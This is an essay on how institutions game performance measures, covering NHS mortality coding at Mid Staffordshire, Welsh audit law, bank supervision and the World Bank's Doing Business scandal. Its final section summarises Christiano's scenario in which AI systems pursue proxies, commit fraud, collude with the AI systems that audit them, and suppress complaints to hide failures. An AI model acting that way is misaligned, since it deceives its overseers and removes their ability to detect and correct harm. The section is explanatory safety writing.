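| The trust's board | Spending, waiting-time targets, foundation status | Blamed its high death rate on poor record-keeping |
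| Primary care trust, which bought local care | Amount and cost of treatment | Had few measures of quality |
| Strategic health authority, which oversaw the region | Targets and budgets | Also suspected the records |
| Monitor, which approved foundation trusts | Finances and management | Relied on the Healthcare Commission to judge care |
| Healthcare Commission, which rated hospitals | Hospitals' own declarations that they met standards | Checked few declarations in person |
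| Councils' scrutiny committees | What managers told them | Waited for others to raise concerns |

The trust had cut about 150 posts to balance its budget. Its finances improved, but no indicator in the table measured the work nurses no longer had time to do. Local councillors asked about savings in 2005 but accepted the managers' assurances because they lacked the expertise to challenge them. The chair of the county council's health committee said that the borough council's committee was responsible for scrutinising the hospital. The borough's chief executive said that his committee relied on the public and other bodies to report problems, and that none had. But when Julie Bailey, whose mother had died at the hospital, wrote to the borough council in February 2008, it told her to take her concerns elsewhere.

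The Healthcare Commission rated the trust's services "good" for 2007–08. When councillors received that rating in November 2008, the Commission had been investigating the hospital for months, but apparently nobody asked how the rating fitted with the investigation. The rating depended largely on self-assessment. Brian Jarman, a professor at Imperial College London, quotes an American review of this system in a comment on Straight Statistics' *The coding maze*. According to the review, the Commission inspected only about 4% of organisations on site each year. When it inspected those it considered at risk, two-thirds of its findings on whether they met a standard contradicted what they had declared.

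### Who noticed

Patients' families noticed first, and Bailey organised many of them into a campaign. Jarman's research unit noticed too. Every month it searched hospital records for unusually high death rates and wrote to the trusts concerned. It sent these alerts voluntarily and had no power to follow them up, though it shared them with the Commission, which was developing its own alerts.

The Commission planned to tell the strategic health authority about its alerts at a meeting in November 2007, but the meeting was cancelled. On 28 January 2008, the Commission asked the trust for information to help decide whether to investigate. Four days later, the trust gained its new status. The trust had not told Monitor about the alerts, and its chief executive later said he had not understood their significance. When the health authority learned of the alerts, one official suggested asking the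 Commission to justify a method that would produce so many false alarms.

That worry was reasonable, because many of the alerts were statistically weak, and the Commission's analysis suggested that record-keeping might explain some of them. According to Digital Health's *Indicators and placards* (2013), CHKS, a company that analysed hospital data, found that the trust was not an outlier on the company's own index. But the alerts only had to be good enough to justify a visit. Once investigators took evidence from patients and staff, they found very poor care in the emergency department and on some wards.

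### How the mortality ratio works

Jarman's main tool was the *hospital standardised mortality ratio*. It compares the number of patients who died in a hospital with the number who would have died if similar patients had faced the average national risk:

mortality ratio = observed deaths ÷ expected deaths × 100

A statistical model estimates each patient's risk of dying from facts such as age, sex, main diagnosis, other illnesses and whether the admission was an emergency. The expected number of deaths is the sum of these risks. Suppose a hospital treats 800 patients who each have a 2% risk and 200 who each have a 17% risk. The expected number of deaths is 16 + 34 = 50. If 60 patients die, the ratio is 60 ÷ 50 × 100 = 120.

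Because 100 represents the national average, the ratio is good for finding a hospital that is worse than others but poor for detecting drift across the whole country. If every hospital neglected its patients equally, all of them would score about 100.

The observed deaths are hard to falsify, but the expected deaths depend on diagnostic codes that the hospital's own staff assign. One code is for palliative care, which relieves the symptoms of patients whom doctors don't expect to cure. The model gives these patients a high risk of death so a hospital isn't penalised for deaths that nobody could have prevented.

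Suppose the invented hospital adds this code to the records of 40 of its high-risk patients, and the model's estimate of their risk of death rises from 17% to 42%. Expected deaths rise by 40 × 0.25 = 10, to 60, so the ratio falls from 120 to 100 even though the same 60 patients died.

### More palliative patients, better ratios

In March 2007 the NHS changed its coding rules. Jarman believed the change allowed hospitals to use the palliative code for patients who were not terminally ill. Use of the code was already increasing. According to Straight Statistics, English hospitals applied it to fewer than 400 deaths a month in 2004 and to 1,800 a month by 2009.

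Three trusts in the West Midlands used the code much more. Jarman told the second inquiry that their use of it rose sharply between the first and third quarters of 2008, around the time the Commission announced its investigation. HSJ, a magazine for health managers, reported in 2011 that it reached about 30% at Mid Staffordshire, almost 40% at George Eliot Hospital and 78% at Walsall. The magazine described these as shares of all patients, but the inquiry's evidence indicates they were shares of patients who died. The average for England in 2008–09 was 7.8% of deaths.

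Jarman called this a "concerted effort" to remove deaths from the hospitals' performance records. The inquiry found no evidence that the three trusts had conspired. Walsall said it had told its staff to correct an earlier underuse of the code, and that they had misread the instruction and applied the code too widely. Its medical director estimated that palliative coding accounted for a third of the recent improvement in its ratio. Mid Staffordshire's coding manager said her changes had begun before the investigation was announced and were unrelated to it. Whether or not anyone cheated, the ratios would have fallen.

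Dr Foster Intelligence, the company that published the ratios, ranked Mid Staffordshire the ninth safest hospital trust in England in 2009, the same year that the Commission's successor called it "appalling". In *Patient coding and the ratings game* (2010), the journalist Nigel Hawkes reported that the trust's ratio for broken hips was 19.87, less than half that of any other hospital in the company's top 30. The trust attributed the low ratio to "substantially improved coding procedures".

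The inquiry's evidence suggests how such a figure could arise. The coding manager had begun to code every death herself. If a woman came in with a broken hip and later died of pneumonia, her main diagnosis could become pneumonia, and her death would no longer count in the hip-fracture group. A patient with the same illnesses who survived might stay in that group. Jarman accepted that recoding only the deaths could have a disproportionate effect. In his analysis, the trust's ratio for hip fractures fell from 259 to 93 in one year.

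Coding probably doesn't account for all of Mid Staffordshire's improvement. Between 2007 and 2009 its expected deaths rose by 50, but its observed deaths fell by 130, which a palliative code cannot cause. Better care may explain part of that fall. Another part could come from the trust no longer counting some people who were dead on arrival as admissions.

The same uncertainty affected the national figures. Dr Foster reported in 2009 that mortality ratios had fallen by 7% in a year, and CHKS's index had halved in five years, but the number of deaths in English hospitals had not fallen. Jarman thought that hospitals were treating sicker patients because milder cases no longer needed a bed, and that a steady number of deaths was therefore a real achievement. CHKS was unconvinced. Deciding between them would have required a record of how ill patients were that didn't depend on hospital coding.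 Both companies also had a stake in the dispute, since they competed for the same customers, and CHKS had publicly pointed out that fuller palliative coding would improve a hospital's ratio.

### How many people died

Newspapers often wrote that poor care at Mid Staffordshire had killed between 400 and 1,200 people. Such figures come from subtracting expected deaths from observed deaths. Paul Taylor notes in *Rigging the death rate* (London Review of Books) that it isn't clear how some newspapers arrived at 1,200.

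The invented hospital had 60 deaths against an expected 50, but bad care didn't necessarily kill the ten "excess" patients. With 50 expected deaths, the number varies by about 7 in either direction through chance alone. Chance was an unlikely explanation at Mid Staffordshire, where the Commission put its probability at less than 5%, according to Full Fact's *How many people died "unnecessarily" at Mid Staffs?*. Ruling out chance still leaves poor care and poor coding as possible causes. In the invented hospital, recoding 40 patients reduced the excess from ten to zero.

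The number could also be too low. The national average includes some avoidable deaths, so patients can die of neglect even at a hospital with no excess deaths. The ratio therefore cannot establish how many people died of neglect at Stafford, or which ones. Mortality ratios also leave out patients who suffered but survived.

Researchers also disagree about whether the hospital standardised mortality ratio is useful at all. If chance were the only cause of variation, 0.2% of English hospitals would have fallen outside the limits that statisticians use to identify outliers, but 40% did. Richard Lilford and Peter Pronovost thought such wide variation could not plausibly reflect the quality of care, and called the ratio "a bad idea that just won't go away". Downar, Sibbald and Lazar add that nobody has validated it as a measure of quality, and that "palliative" is hard to define. *Strengths and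 weaknesses of hospital standardised mortality ratios* (Bottle, Jarman and Aylin, 2011) defends the ratio as a way to help identify poor hospitals.

Jarman's best evidence is that inspectors found poor care at both Mid Staffordshire and Basildon, two trusts that had high ratios and good official ratings. He had also found that the ratios matched inspectors' findings across many hospitals, while the trusts' self-reported measures did not. This supports using the ratio to decide where to send inspectors, but gives much less support to league tables, which give trusts a reason to change the codes. Basildon, for example, decided to recruit more coders when it learned that it had the worst ratio in England.

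Digital Health's *Mid Staffs report demands stats overhaul* (2010) reported that the first Francis inquiry had asked for an independent group to review how the NHS calculated and published mortality statistics. An official mortality index followed in October 2011. It includes deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital and makes no adjustment for palliative care. Hospitals therefore can't improve their score on it by overusing the palliative care code, but a hospital that cares for many dying people may look worse than it is.

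### Shared goals in Wales

At Stafford, many bodies were watching one hospital. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 addresses a wider problem, in which many public bodies affect the same people but each pursues its own aims. It sets seven goals for Wales, including better health, greater equality and a natural environment that can withstand change. The Welsh Government, councils, health boards and other listed public bodies must work towards these goals.

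Each body must publish objectives designed to contribute as much as possible to all seven goals, and must take all reasonable steps to meet them. Under the Act's five "ways of working", a body must also consider the long term, try to prevent problems, involve the public, collaborate with others, and consider how its objectives affect those of other bodies. The last duty, which the Act calls integration, is the most relevant to metric drift. It would have required the ten invented institutions that each passed 12 minutes of paperwork a week to the public to consider the effect on one another's aims, though each might still have decided that 12 minutes was too little to matter.

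Under the Act, the Auditor General for Wales must examine every listed body at least once between Welsh elections to check whether it followed the five ways of working when it set its objectives and acted on them. The Future Generations Commissioner advises public bodies and can formally review any of them under section 20. A body must publish a response to the Commissioner's recommendations, but it can reject them if it has a good reason or prefers another course. Neither the Auditor General nor the Commissioner can order a body to change a decision.

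Audit Wales, the Auditor General's office, examined 44 bodies between 2015 and 2020. Its second major report, *No time to lose*, published in 2025, drew together work on subjects including housing, health and social care, and climate. The report found good examples, but also large differences within and between organisations, and the health system in particular was behind. Business News Wales reported that some bodies had given the Act little or no explicit consideration. The Auditor General, Adrian Crompton, concluded that the Act was "not driving the system-wide change that was intended".

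A committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, reached a similar verdict in March 2026. The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's *Fit for the Future?* (2026) judged the Act radical and ambitious, but its implementation slow and its results mixed. Few members of the public had heard of the Act, and those who gave evidence were frustrated that it had made so little difference to their lives. But the committee found that public bodies were adequately meeting the Act's planning and reporting requirements, so the Act was working by that measure.

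The weakness is clearest in funding. Auditors and the committee agree that public bodies should spend more on prevention. In 2025 the Auditor General recommended that the Welsh Government improve its understanding of how much public bodies invest in prevention and what effect it has. The government rejected the recommendation, and the committee asked it to reconsider. An accounting rule also stops the Commissioner from carrying over savings to pay for section 20 reviews, which the committee regards as an effective way to hold bodies to account. The committee wants the next government to consider having the Senedd appoint and fund the Commissioner, so that ministers no longer control the budget of someone who reviews their work.

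The committee also wants the government to consider letting the Commissioner take public bodies to court over decisions that conflict with the Act. Mick Antoniw, a Labour politician who scrutinised the original bill and sits on the committee, had warned that the Act could become a "bureaucratic tick-box exercise", according to the Caerphilly Observer. Legal action would make the Act harder to ignore, but might also encourage bodies to write documents that would stand up in court. The committee's main recommendations are for the government that took office after the May 2026 election, which it says should review the Act by June 2027 and make any changes before the next election, in 2030.

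### Procedures and outcomes

The Auditor General mainly examines procedures. An examination can establish that a health board consulted patients and considered the next 25 years, but it doesn't test whether local people are healthier. Wales measures outcomes through national indicators chosen by ministers, much like the dashboard that the United Nations' experts proposed, but these describe the whole country. The indicators can help detect whether life in Wales is getting worse, and the examinations can show which bodies ignored the Act, but nothing in the system connects a particular decline to a particular body's decisions.

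There are good reasons to audit how a public body makes decisions rather than the outcomes. A council's housing policy might take 20 years to affect residents' health, and many other things will affect their health in that time. An auditor who held the council responsible for healthy life expectancy would be punishing or rewarding it mostly for things it didn't control. High stakes on an outcome would also give people a reason to distort the records, as they may have done with palliative care. Auditing decisions avoids both problems and gives the body advice it can use at once. The committee supports broadening the Auditor General's duties, which would let auditors look beyond the setting of objectives and the steps taken to meet them.

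Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, had described the dangers of this kind of audit in *The Audit Society* (1997). British governments from the 1980s onwards gave managers more freedom and relied on audits to keep them accountable. Auditors couldn't observe most of the work of a hospital or a university, so they checked its internal systems for controlling quality instead. Organisations responded by making themselves easy to audit, with written objectives, procedures and records. Power thought that staff might maintain this paperwork for the auditors while the real work went on unaffected, or might organise the work around the paperwork and do it worse as a result. In either case the audit would reassure the public without giving them much information. When a scandal exposed the failure, the usual response was to demand more audits.

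The Healthcare Commission's ratings closely fit the description of audit as a comforting ritual. The Commission asked trusts whether they met its standards, and Mid Staffordshire received a good rating based on its own declarations while its patients went thirsty. The Welsh findings fit less well. Bodies there produce the required plans without the intended change, but the Auditor General reported this publicly instead of offering reassurance.

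Power's argument is much weaker against audits that examine the work itself. The police inspectors who listened to recordings of calls in 2014 found hundreds of thousands of unrecorded crimes, and the Commission's investigators found the neglect at Stafford by talking to patients and staff. Such audits are too expensive to do everywhere, but an auditor can use death rates, complaints and surveys to choose some places, pick others at random, and examine what happened to people there. The random visits matter because an institution that has learned to produce healthy indicators won't stand out in the data.

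### Banks that are safe one at a time

Financial supervisors have thought longer than most auditors about how sound institutions can form an unsound system. In *Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation?*, Borio (2003) distinguishes two approaches. A *microprudential* supervisor tries to keep each bank safe and treats the risks around it as given. A *macroprudential* supervisor tries to prevent losses large enough to damage the whole economy, and recognises that banks' own behaviour creates part of the risk.

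In an invented example, ten banks each hold $50 million of the same bond. Each has $6 million of capital to absorb losses and must keep at least $5 million. Investors become nervous, so each bank decides to sell $10 million of the bond, which a supervisor reviewing that bank alone would approve as cautious. If only one bank sold, the price would fall by 0.3%, costing it at most $150,000. When all ten sell, the price falls by 3%, and each bank loses up to $1.5 million. This leaves each with as little as $4.5 million of capital, below the minimum.

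Borio argues that it is therefore not enough for every bank to be sound if the system is to be safe. Nor is it strictly necessary, because an economy can survive the failure of a small bank with few links to the others. He would start from the largest loss the whole system can tolerate, then set limits for each bank according to how much it adds to the system's risk. Banks with the same investments would face tighter limits because they are likely to get into trouble together. In later work, Borio attributed financial crises partly to "fallacies of composition", the mistake of assuming that what is safe for one bank is safe for all of them together.

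Supervisors can make the same mistake as banks. In the early 1990s one American regulator became stricter about banks' property lending, and the Federal Reserve worried that this would increase risk across the economy. Borio saw the disagreement as a sign that supervisors were reluctant to consider the combined effect of their rules.

In public services, his approach would start with a loss people have suffered, such as the missing 2 hours a week in the paperwork example, and divide responsibility for it among the institutions. This is harder than supervising banks, whose losses are all measured in money and whose accounts follow common rules. Bank supervisors also have more power. Since 2013 a committee at the Bank of England has been able to direct regulators to tighten certain rules to protect the whole system, even if no bank has broken them.

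## The World Bank's Doing Business ranking

A check measure works best while nobody has much reason to influence it. The World Bank's annual *Doing Business* report, which ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company, lost that advantage as it became famous. The Bank launched it in 2003 to expose slow and costly regulation that governments seldom measured. Within a decade, national leaders were setting targets for their country's rank. The Bank ended the report in 2021 after outside investigators concluded that senior Bank managers had pressed staff to change some of the figures.

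### How the ranking worked

By 2019 *Doing Business* ranked 190 countries on 41 indicators in ten topics, such as starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes. The World Bank's *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020), an internal audit, says a team of about 60 people processed some 490,000 data points a year. Most came from questionnaires to local experts, mainly lawyers, judges and notaries, according to LIRNEasia's *How Business is Done in the Developing World* (2015). To make the answers comparable, the team asked everyone about the same standard case, such as opening a limited company with local owners in the country's largest business city. For a few very large countries, including China, it combined the results from two cities.

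The Bank set a best and a worst value for each indicator and placed every country between them:

score = (worst value − country's value) ÷ (worst value − best value) × 100

Suppose the worst value for opening a company is 100 days and the best is zero. A country that takes 40 days scores 60 for time, and a new law that cuts this to 20 days raises that score to 80. Time was one of four equally weighted parts of its topic, and the ten topics also had equal weights, so the overall score rises by 20 ÷ 4 ÷ 10 = 0.5 points. The middle of the ranking was crowded, so a government could move its country up several places by changing one rule for one kind of company in one city. In the 2018 edition, a difference of 0.8 points changed China's rank by seven places.

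Many governments tried to raise their rank. In 2012 Vladimir Putin signed a decree to raise Russia from 120th place to 50th by 2015 and 20th by 2018. Narendra Modi wanted India, which ranked 142nd soon after he took office, to reach the top 50. In the 2020 edition India was 63rd and Russia 28th. ESI's *Silly rankings don't help* points out that Kazakhstan, Russia and Azerbaijan all ranked above Switzerland in that edition. The Bank itself offered no reward for a high rank. Politicians made the rank matter by promising the public a high one, and the Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency, used some of the figures to decide which countries could receive its grants.

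### Rules and deals

The Bank also ran the Enterprise Surveys, which asked company managers how long they had actually waited for permits, licences and imports. *Deals versus Rules* (Hallward-Driemeier, Khun-Jush and Pritchett, 2010) compared their answers with the Doing Business figures for Africa and found the two "virtually uncorrelated". *How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, 2015) made the comparison across developing countries and again found that the time the law required was a poor guide to the time companies reported.

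They argue that where the state is weak, companies make deals with officials instead of following the rules. In a hypothetical country, the law requires 200 days of procedures for a building permit. A builder with connections pays an official and gets the permit in 20 days, while one without connections waits 150. Parliament then cuts the legal requirement to 60 days, and the country's score jumps. The builder with connections still pays and waits 20 days. The other may wait as long as before, because the permit office has no more staff.

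In *Doing business in a deals world*, Kar, Pritchett and colleagues write that reforms that only change the rules assume that companies get their permits by following the rules and that officials carry out the required checks before granting them. Where neither assumption holds, a better rank may change little for anyone. There is still a case for cutting heavy rules, because the African study found that more burdensome procedures left more room for deals, and that companies that avoided the official costs paid to do so. A reform might therefore reduce bribery even if waiting times stayed the same.

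These comparisons don't measure the effect of any particular reform. The two sources should differ somewhat even if both are accurate, because one describes a standard company that obeys every rule and the other describes whichever companies applied. But that difference is unlikely to explain a correlation near zero. Readers could learn little from the Bank's ranking about what companies experienced, and the Bank already owned a survey that could have given them more information.

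### China's seven places

The draft of the 2018 edition ranked China 85th, down from 78th. China's score had improved, but nearby countries had improved more. Machen, Jones and colleagues, lawyers whom the Bank engaged to find out who changed the data and why, reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees. Their report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (2021), reconstructs what happened after the draft.

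In October 2017 the Bank was asking its member governments for more capital, and Chinese officials had complained for months that the ranking ignored their reforms. Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, told the team to calculate China's rank with Hong Kong's data included, which would have raised China to 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, rejected this for political reasons. A manager suggested counting only the better of Beijing and Shanghai, and Georgieva asked for a simulation. But the same change would have raised other countries too.

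Simeon Djankov, a founder of the report who was then advising Georgieva, worked with its managers on another solution. They looked for answers that someone could reasonably question and that they could change without affecting other countries. They changed three, including the credit China received for a law on secured loans, and China ranked 78th, the same as the year before.

The table shows the Bank's later corrections, as reported by the Taipei Times (2020) and Scroll.in's *Ease of doing business*.

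| Edition | Country | Published rank | Corrected rank | Other effect of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | China | 78 | 85 | Score fell from 65.3 to 64.5 |
| 2020 | Saudi Arabia | 62 | 63 | No longer the most improved country |
| 2020 | United Arab Emirates | 16 | 16 | Slightly lower score |
| 2020 | Azerbaijan | 34 | 28 | Joined the ten most improved |

In the draft for 2020, Jordan led the list of most improved countries and Saudi Arabia came second. Djankov, by then in charge of the department, sent an employee to check Jordan's reforms. When they proved genuine, the team raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. Azerbaijan's case is harder to judge because Djankov suspected its government of influencing the local experts, a real danger for any ranking that relies on people living under the government they assess. The team checked the data and confirmed most of the reforms, but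 he still had three left out. He also brought forward a change of method after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score, although it also changed many other countries' scores.

Machen and colleagues found no proof that Kim had ordered the changes. Djankov denied any role in revising the 2018 edition, and Georgieva denied asking him to take one, but the investigators found the report's managers more credible, partly because of emails and building-access records. Georgieva, who by 2021 headed the International Monetary Fund, disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her, as quoted in Niepelt's *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*. The Fund's board kept her in the post, saying the evidence did not conclusively show that she had played an improper role. The dispute over who was responsible doesn't affect the corrected figures, which came from a separate review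 of the data.

The Bank had a stake in the results because it needed China's goodwill as a shareholder and sold advice to the governments it ranked. Saudi Arabia was paying for a series of advisory projects, some on subjects the ranking covered, and Djankov had predicted in a speech there that the Bank's advice would bring large gains. A better result would make the advice look worth the money. After the 2018 edition, senior managers also arranged projects to help China improve its results. The Bank was therefore no longer an outsider with nothing to gain from a good result, as the producer of a check measure needs to be.

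### What replaced it

Staff reported the irregularities in June 2020, after Djankov had left. The World Bank paused the report that summer and ended it in September 2021. Its successor, Business Ready (B-READY), first appeared in October 2024 and covered 50 economies.

B-READY scores each of its ten topics in three parts: the rules, the public services that help companies follow them, and how well both work in practice. Experts still answer the questions about law, but much of the information on practice comes from the Enterprise Surveys. The Bank publishes the detailed data and a manual on how it collects them. It doesn't publish a single overall ranking that a president could put in a decree, although anyone can create one by averaging the scores.

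These changes address several of the investigators' recommendations. Machen and colleagues had also asked for routine audits from outside the team, tighter limits on who sees the results early, and more separation between the people who score countries and those who advise them. B-READY is too new for anyone to know whether its safeguards will hold up in a dispute with a large shareholder. The Bank still advises governments that it scores. Because companies' answers now affect the scores, governments also have a new reason to care what companies tell interviewers.

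### Happiness as a policy goal

Wellbeing surveys could be distorted in the same way. The economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer argued in *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?* (2007) that happiness data are fairly trustworthy only while little depends on them. Once a government commits itself to raising a national happiness index, it has a reason to leave out unhappy groups, alter the questions or promote whichever measure has risen. Respondents also have a reason to exaggerate in whichever direction helps their side. Frey and Stutzer would use happiness research to inform public debate and compare institutions, and leave the choice of goals to voters.

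The Doing Business case supports the fear about the people who produce an index. Dishonest survey answers are a smaller worry unless somebody organises them. In a sample of 1,000, one person who answers 0 instead of 8 lowers the average by only 0.008 points. If a campaign persuaded a tenth of the sample to subtract 3 points each, the average would fall by 0.3. A government that wanted a lower figure could also get one without a campaign or a lie, by putting questions about politics first. Angus Deaton found that this lowers ratings.

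Supporters of wellbeing measures reply that a figure nobody acts on is useless. The United Nations expert group that proposed the 31 indicators in 2026 says a framework's value lies entirely in whether and how people use it. Egypt's falling life ratings, for example, helped nobody while they were unpublished. The two positions are partly compatible, because a government can act on a measure without promising to raise it. A finance ministry that sees life satisfaction fall can look for the cause and spend money on addressing it. The risk Frey and Stutzer describe grows when someone gains or loses depending on the number itself.

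The expert group would go some way towards that by bringing the indicators into budgets and *concessional finance*, meaning loans on easier terms than the market offers. It also wants governments to use them to compare the costs and benefits of policies and to hold officials to account, and lenders to use them to assess countries' debts. It expects comparisons between countries to create "incentives for improvement", but it doesn't explain how to protect the figures once loans depend on them.

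Even the direction of the pressure is unclear. A government gains from a low score if lenders favour countries in need, and from a high one if they reward progress. It would also want a high score to show its own voters. A reader of the figures could not tell how far these motives offset each other, and so could not correct for them. Luis Martínez's findings on growth figures and cheap loans suggest that such motives matter.

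As soon as governments met to discuss the report, they disagreed about whether the indicators should influence who gets concessional finance, according to a machine-generated transcript from the United Nations. A group of 19 middle-income countries, including Mexico and the Philippines, wanted them to. Average income can disqualify such countries even though most of the world's poor live in them. Armenia and Timor-Leste made similar appeals. Canada, Australia and New Zealand did not see this as the indicators' main purpose, because other indices already help lenders look beyond income. Small island states did not want one of those indices, the Multidimensional Vulnerability Index, to be renegotiated.

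Pakistan said that if the indicators affected finance, countries would need to know how lenders would interpret and weigh them. Russia feared that others could use subjective measures to deprive countries of money, and China preferred objective measures and authoritative sources such as government statistics. These objections concern how lenders might use the figures, and the speakers said little about how governments might influence them.

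One of the group's technical suggestions, country-led surveys, would make that problem worse. Gallup now supplies the life satisfaction and loneliness figures for more than 140 countries, and the group wants to rely less on a private company. National surveys could be larger and more secure, but the data would then come from the government being assessed instead of an organization that no government runs, possibly just as loans began to depend on the answers. Keeping an outside survey alongside the national ones would avoid this.

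### Ways to protect a check

The simplest protection is to attach no rewards to the measure. It also has the strongest evidence, which comes from comparisons of American states' own tests with NAEP. But a publisher can't always stop others from attaching rewards. Russia, for example, aimed for 20th place though the Bank never told it to.

In *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System to Pursue Two Objectives* (2013), the economist Derek Neal recommends separate tests for rewarding teachers and measuring learning. A test that tracks learning over time has to resemble last year's, which makes coaching possible. A test used only to decide teachers' rewards can compare pupils who sit it in the same year, so its questions and format can change every time. A second test, with no stakes, then tracks learning. The inflated scores in Kentucky and Texas are good evidence that one test serves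 both purposes badly, but they don't show that teachers would teach better under Neal's arrangement. By the same principle, lenders could allocate loans by income and exposure to natural disasters, and use life satisfaction only to check whether the loans helped.

Another option is to make the assessment harder to predict, as Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood suggested in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), a study of targets in the English health service. In March 2003 the government judged emergency departments on their waiting times during one week that it had announced beforehand. Hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations for that week.

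Unpredictable assessment could discourage institutions from polishing their measures. Suppose an institution can polish any of 20 measures with 1 unit of effort each, and every good result that counts is worth 3 units to it. If all 20 count, polishing each one is worthwhile. If the assessor draws five at random afterwards, polishing one measure brings an expected gain of 3 × 5/20 = 0.75 units, less than the effort it takes. A real improvement that takes 2 units of effort and raises four measures together is still worthwhile, with an expected gain of 3 units. But the random draw would also discourage real work that raises only one measure, so it suits institutions whose good work raises many measures.

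The 2014 police audit is evidence that surprise helps, because the inspectors used records from before they announced the inspection. But it was a single exercise, and there is less evidence that institutions stay honest for years under a system of random checks.

Several independent producers can expose a false figure, as provincial statistical offices and online prices did in Argentina, but the producers need different sources as well as different owners. Doing Business and the Enterprise Surveys had the same owner, but comparing them was informative because the first asked lawyers and the second asked managers. Two separate organisations that questioned the same lawyers might agree with each other and both be wrong.

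Open data lets outsiders recalculate a ranking. In January 2018 Paul Romer, then the Bank's chief economist, suggested that changes in method had unfairly lowered Chile's rank. Justin Sandefur and Divyanshi Wadhwa of the Center for Global Development, a research institute, recalculated the ranking from published data with a constant method, and most of Chile's movement disappeared. An outside audit later found no evidence of deliberate manipulation in Chile's case. Romer maintains in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* that later events proved him right to worry about how easily someone could manipulate the rankings.

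A public record of late changes would have been more useful than publishing the final data. The managers had chosen changes to China's score that looked reasonable, so the final data would probably not have exposed them. The World Bank audit counted 112 changes made after the drafts of three editions had circulated inside the Bank. Nine had no adequate explanation on file, and these were the irregularities that staff later reported.

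### Who checks the checkers

People can put pressure on auditors too, so every check seems to need another behind it, without end. The Doing Business team had tried a short series of checks, in which three people were supposed to approve each country's answers on each topic. Before the draft of the 2018 edition circulated, the team had failed to complete this review in 37% of cases. For the 2020 edition, it failed to do so in only one of 2,221 cases, yet it later altered the figures of three countries in that edition. Five of the nine irregularities in the two editions had passed all three reviewers.

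Extra reviewers help when they work independently. If each catches 80% of improper changes, one reviewer lets through 20%, two let through 4% and three 0.8%. But suppose one improper change in ten comes from someone every reviewer is afraid to contradict. Then at least 10% will get through, however many reviewers there are. The auditors interviewed 15 members of the team. Nine said they had felt pressure to manipulate data, and eight of those nine said they had done it.

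The next checker should therefore depend on different people for its money and promotions, but it need not rank above the last one. Bodies with opposing interests can watch each other, as opposition politicians and private economists watched Argentina's statistics institute. The chain of checks can also end with something outsiders can verify themselves. Cannell refuted the American states' claims using only arithmetic, and Alberto Cavallo refuted Argentina's inflation figures with prices from a supermarket's website. Neither approach gives certainty, since rivals may share a mistake and a website covers only some prices. At some point another check would take more effort than its findings would justify, and it is reasonable to stop there and examine a few cases at random.

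The eight Bank employees who had made the changes disclosed them nearly three years after the first one. The Bank's review process had not uncovered the changes. According to Machen and colleagues, the employees had not gone to the ethics office earlier because they feared for their jobs, and Djankov had told a team meeting that he had connections in that office and would find out who complained. Some were still afraid of him more than a year after he left.

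## AI systems working to many institutions' measures

The World Bank employees who disclosed the changes to *Doing Business* understood how the ranking worked and could see that some of its figures were wrong. The first half of Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (March 2019) describes how a society could run short of people who know enough to notice such errors. He developed the scenario in 2021.

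### From measures to patches

The scenario starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. Someone can use trial and error to find messages that get Bob to vote for Alice, but not to help him decide whether electing her would lead to the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows which advice was good. *Machine learning*, the method behind modern AI, searches through a huge number of strategies and keeps those that score well, so it helps most with goals that have a score. Christiano also contrasts reducing reported crime with preventing crime, and raising reported life satisfaction with helping people live well.

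Institutions already favour measurable goals, and Christiano expects AI to strengthen this tendency. In his scenario, companies, police forces and legislatures hand more decisions to systems that optimise proxies such as profit or the number of complaints, and for a while people really do get richer.

Then some of the proxies fail, and people patch them. In the 2021 version, an automated financial adviser puts a client's savings into a Ponzi scheme. A factory's system colludes with the systems that audit it and produces an excellent quarterly report with no revenue behind it. The owners fix both problems without much difficulty by heavily penalising the systems whenever a fraud or a false audit later comes to light.

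In an invented example of such a penalty, honest advice adds $5,000 a year to a client's balance. A fraudulent scheme adds $10,000 on paper, but the company deducts $50,000 from the adviser's score if an audit exposes it. If audits expose half of these schemes, their average score is 10,000 − 0.5 × 50,000 = −$15,000, and training eliminates them. If audits expose only one in twenty, the average is 10,000 − 0.05 × 50,000 = $7,500, which beats honest advice. Fraud scores higher than honest advice whenever the chance of exposure is below 10%. Doubling the penalty lowers that threshold to 5%, but a penalty of any size has no effect on schemes that audits never expose.

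People therefore have to improve the audits too, by adding cameras and sensors and auditing the auditors. Christiano thinks this would work for some time. But the economy grows more complicated, until designing the next patch is too hard for unaided people and they give that job to AI systems as well. Christiano's *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* notes that people who deploy an AI system today often have to understand it well, but that the work of understanding a field and applying AI to it is likely to be automated. People can then judge a patch only by its results, such as how many problems anyone reports, so a system that prevents reports of problems scores as well as one that prevents the problems.

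In Christiano's story, some people train AI watchdogs to look for hidden dangers. The watchdogs can always produce an alarming account, and nobody can tell the real warnings from the false ones. Some automated auditors always find nothing wrong, while more sceptical ones always report a problem but can't demonstrate it in terms a person could follow. People who take a factory apart find machines whose purpose they can't work out. At Mid Staffordshire, an official also worried about false alarms, but investigators could settle the matter by talking to patients and staff.

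His police example shows why this would disable the checks that have worked so far. In England and Wales, the victim survey exposed a fault in the police figures because the police had little influence over what householders told interviewers. In his scenario, the same AI systems both reduce complaints and raise the public's reported sense of security, eventually by hiding failures and suppressing complaints.

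### Whether people would stop it

The main objection is that people who saw the harm would stop it. On this view, people try a new method everywhere, notice where it gives silly answers and stop using it there. In the 1950s the mathematician George Dantzig, who had invented a leading method of optimization, used it to plan his own diet. The computer's menu included 500 gallons of vinegar. When he removed vinegar from the list of foods, the computer suggested 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he settled for a common-sense diet. Similarly, YouTube's recommendation system once maximized clicks, and the company later changed it to learn from users' feedback.

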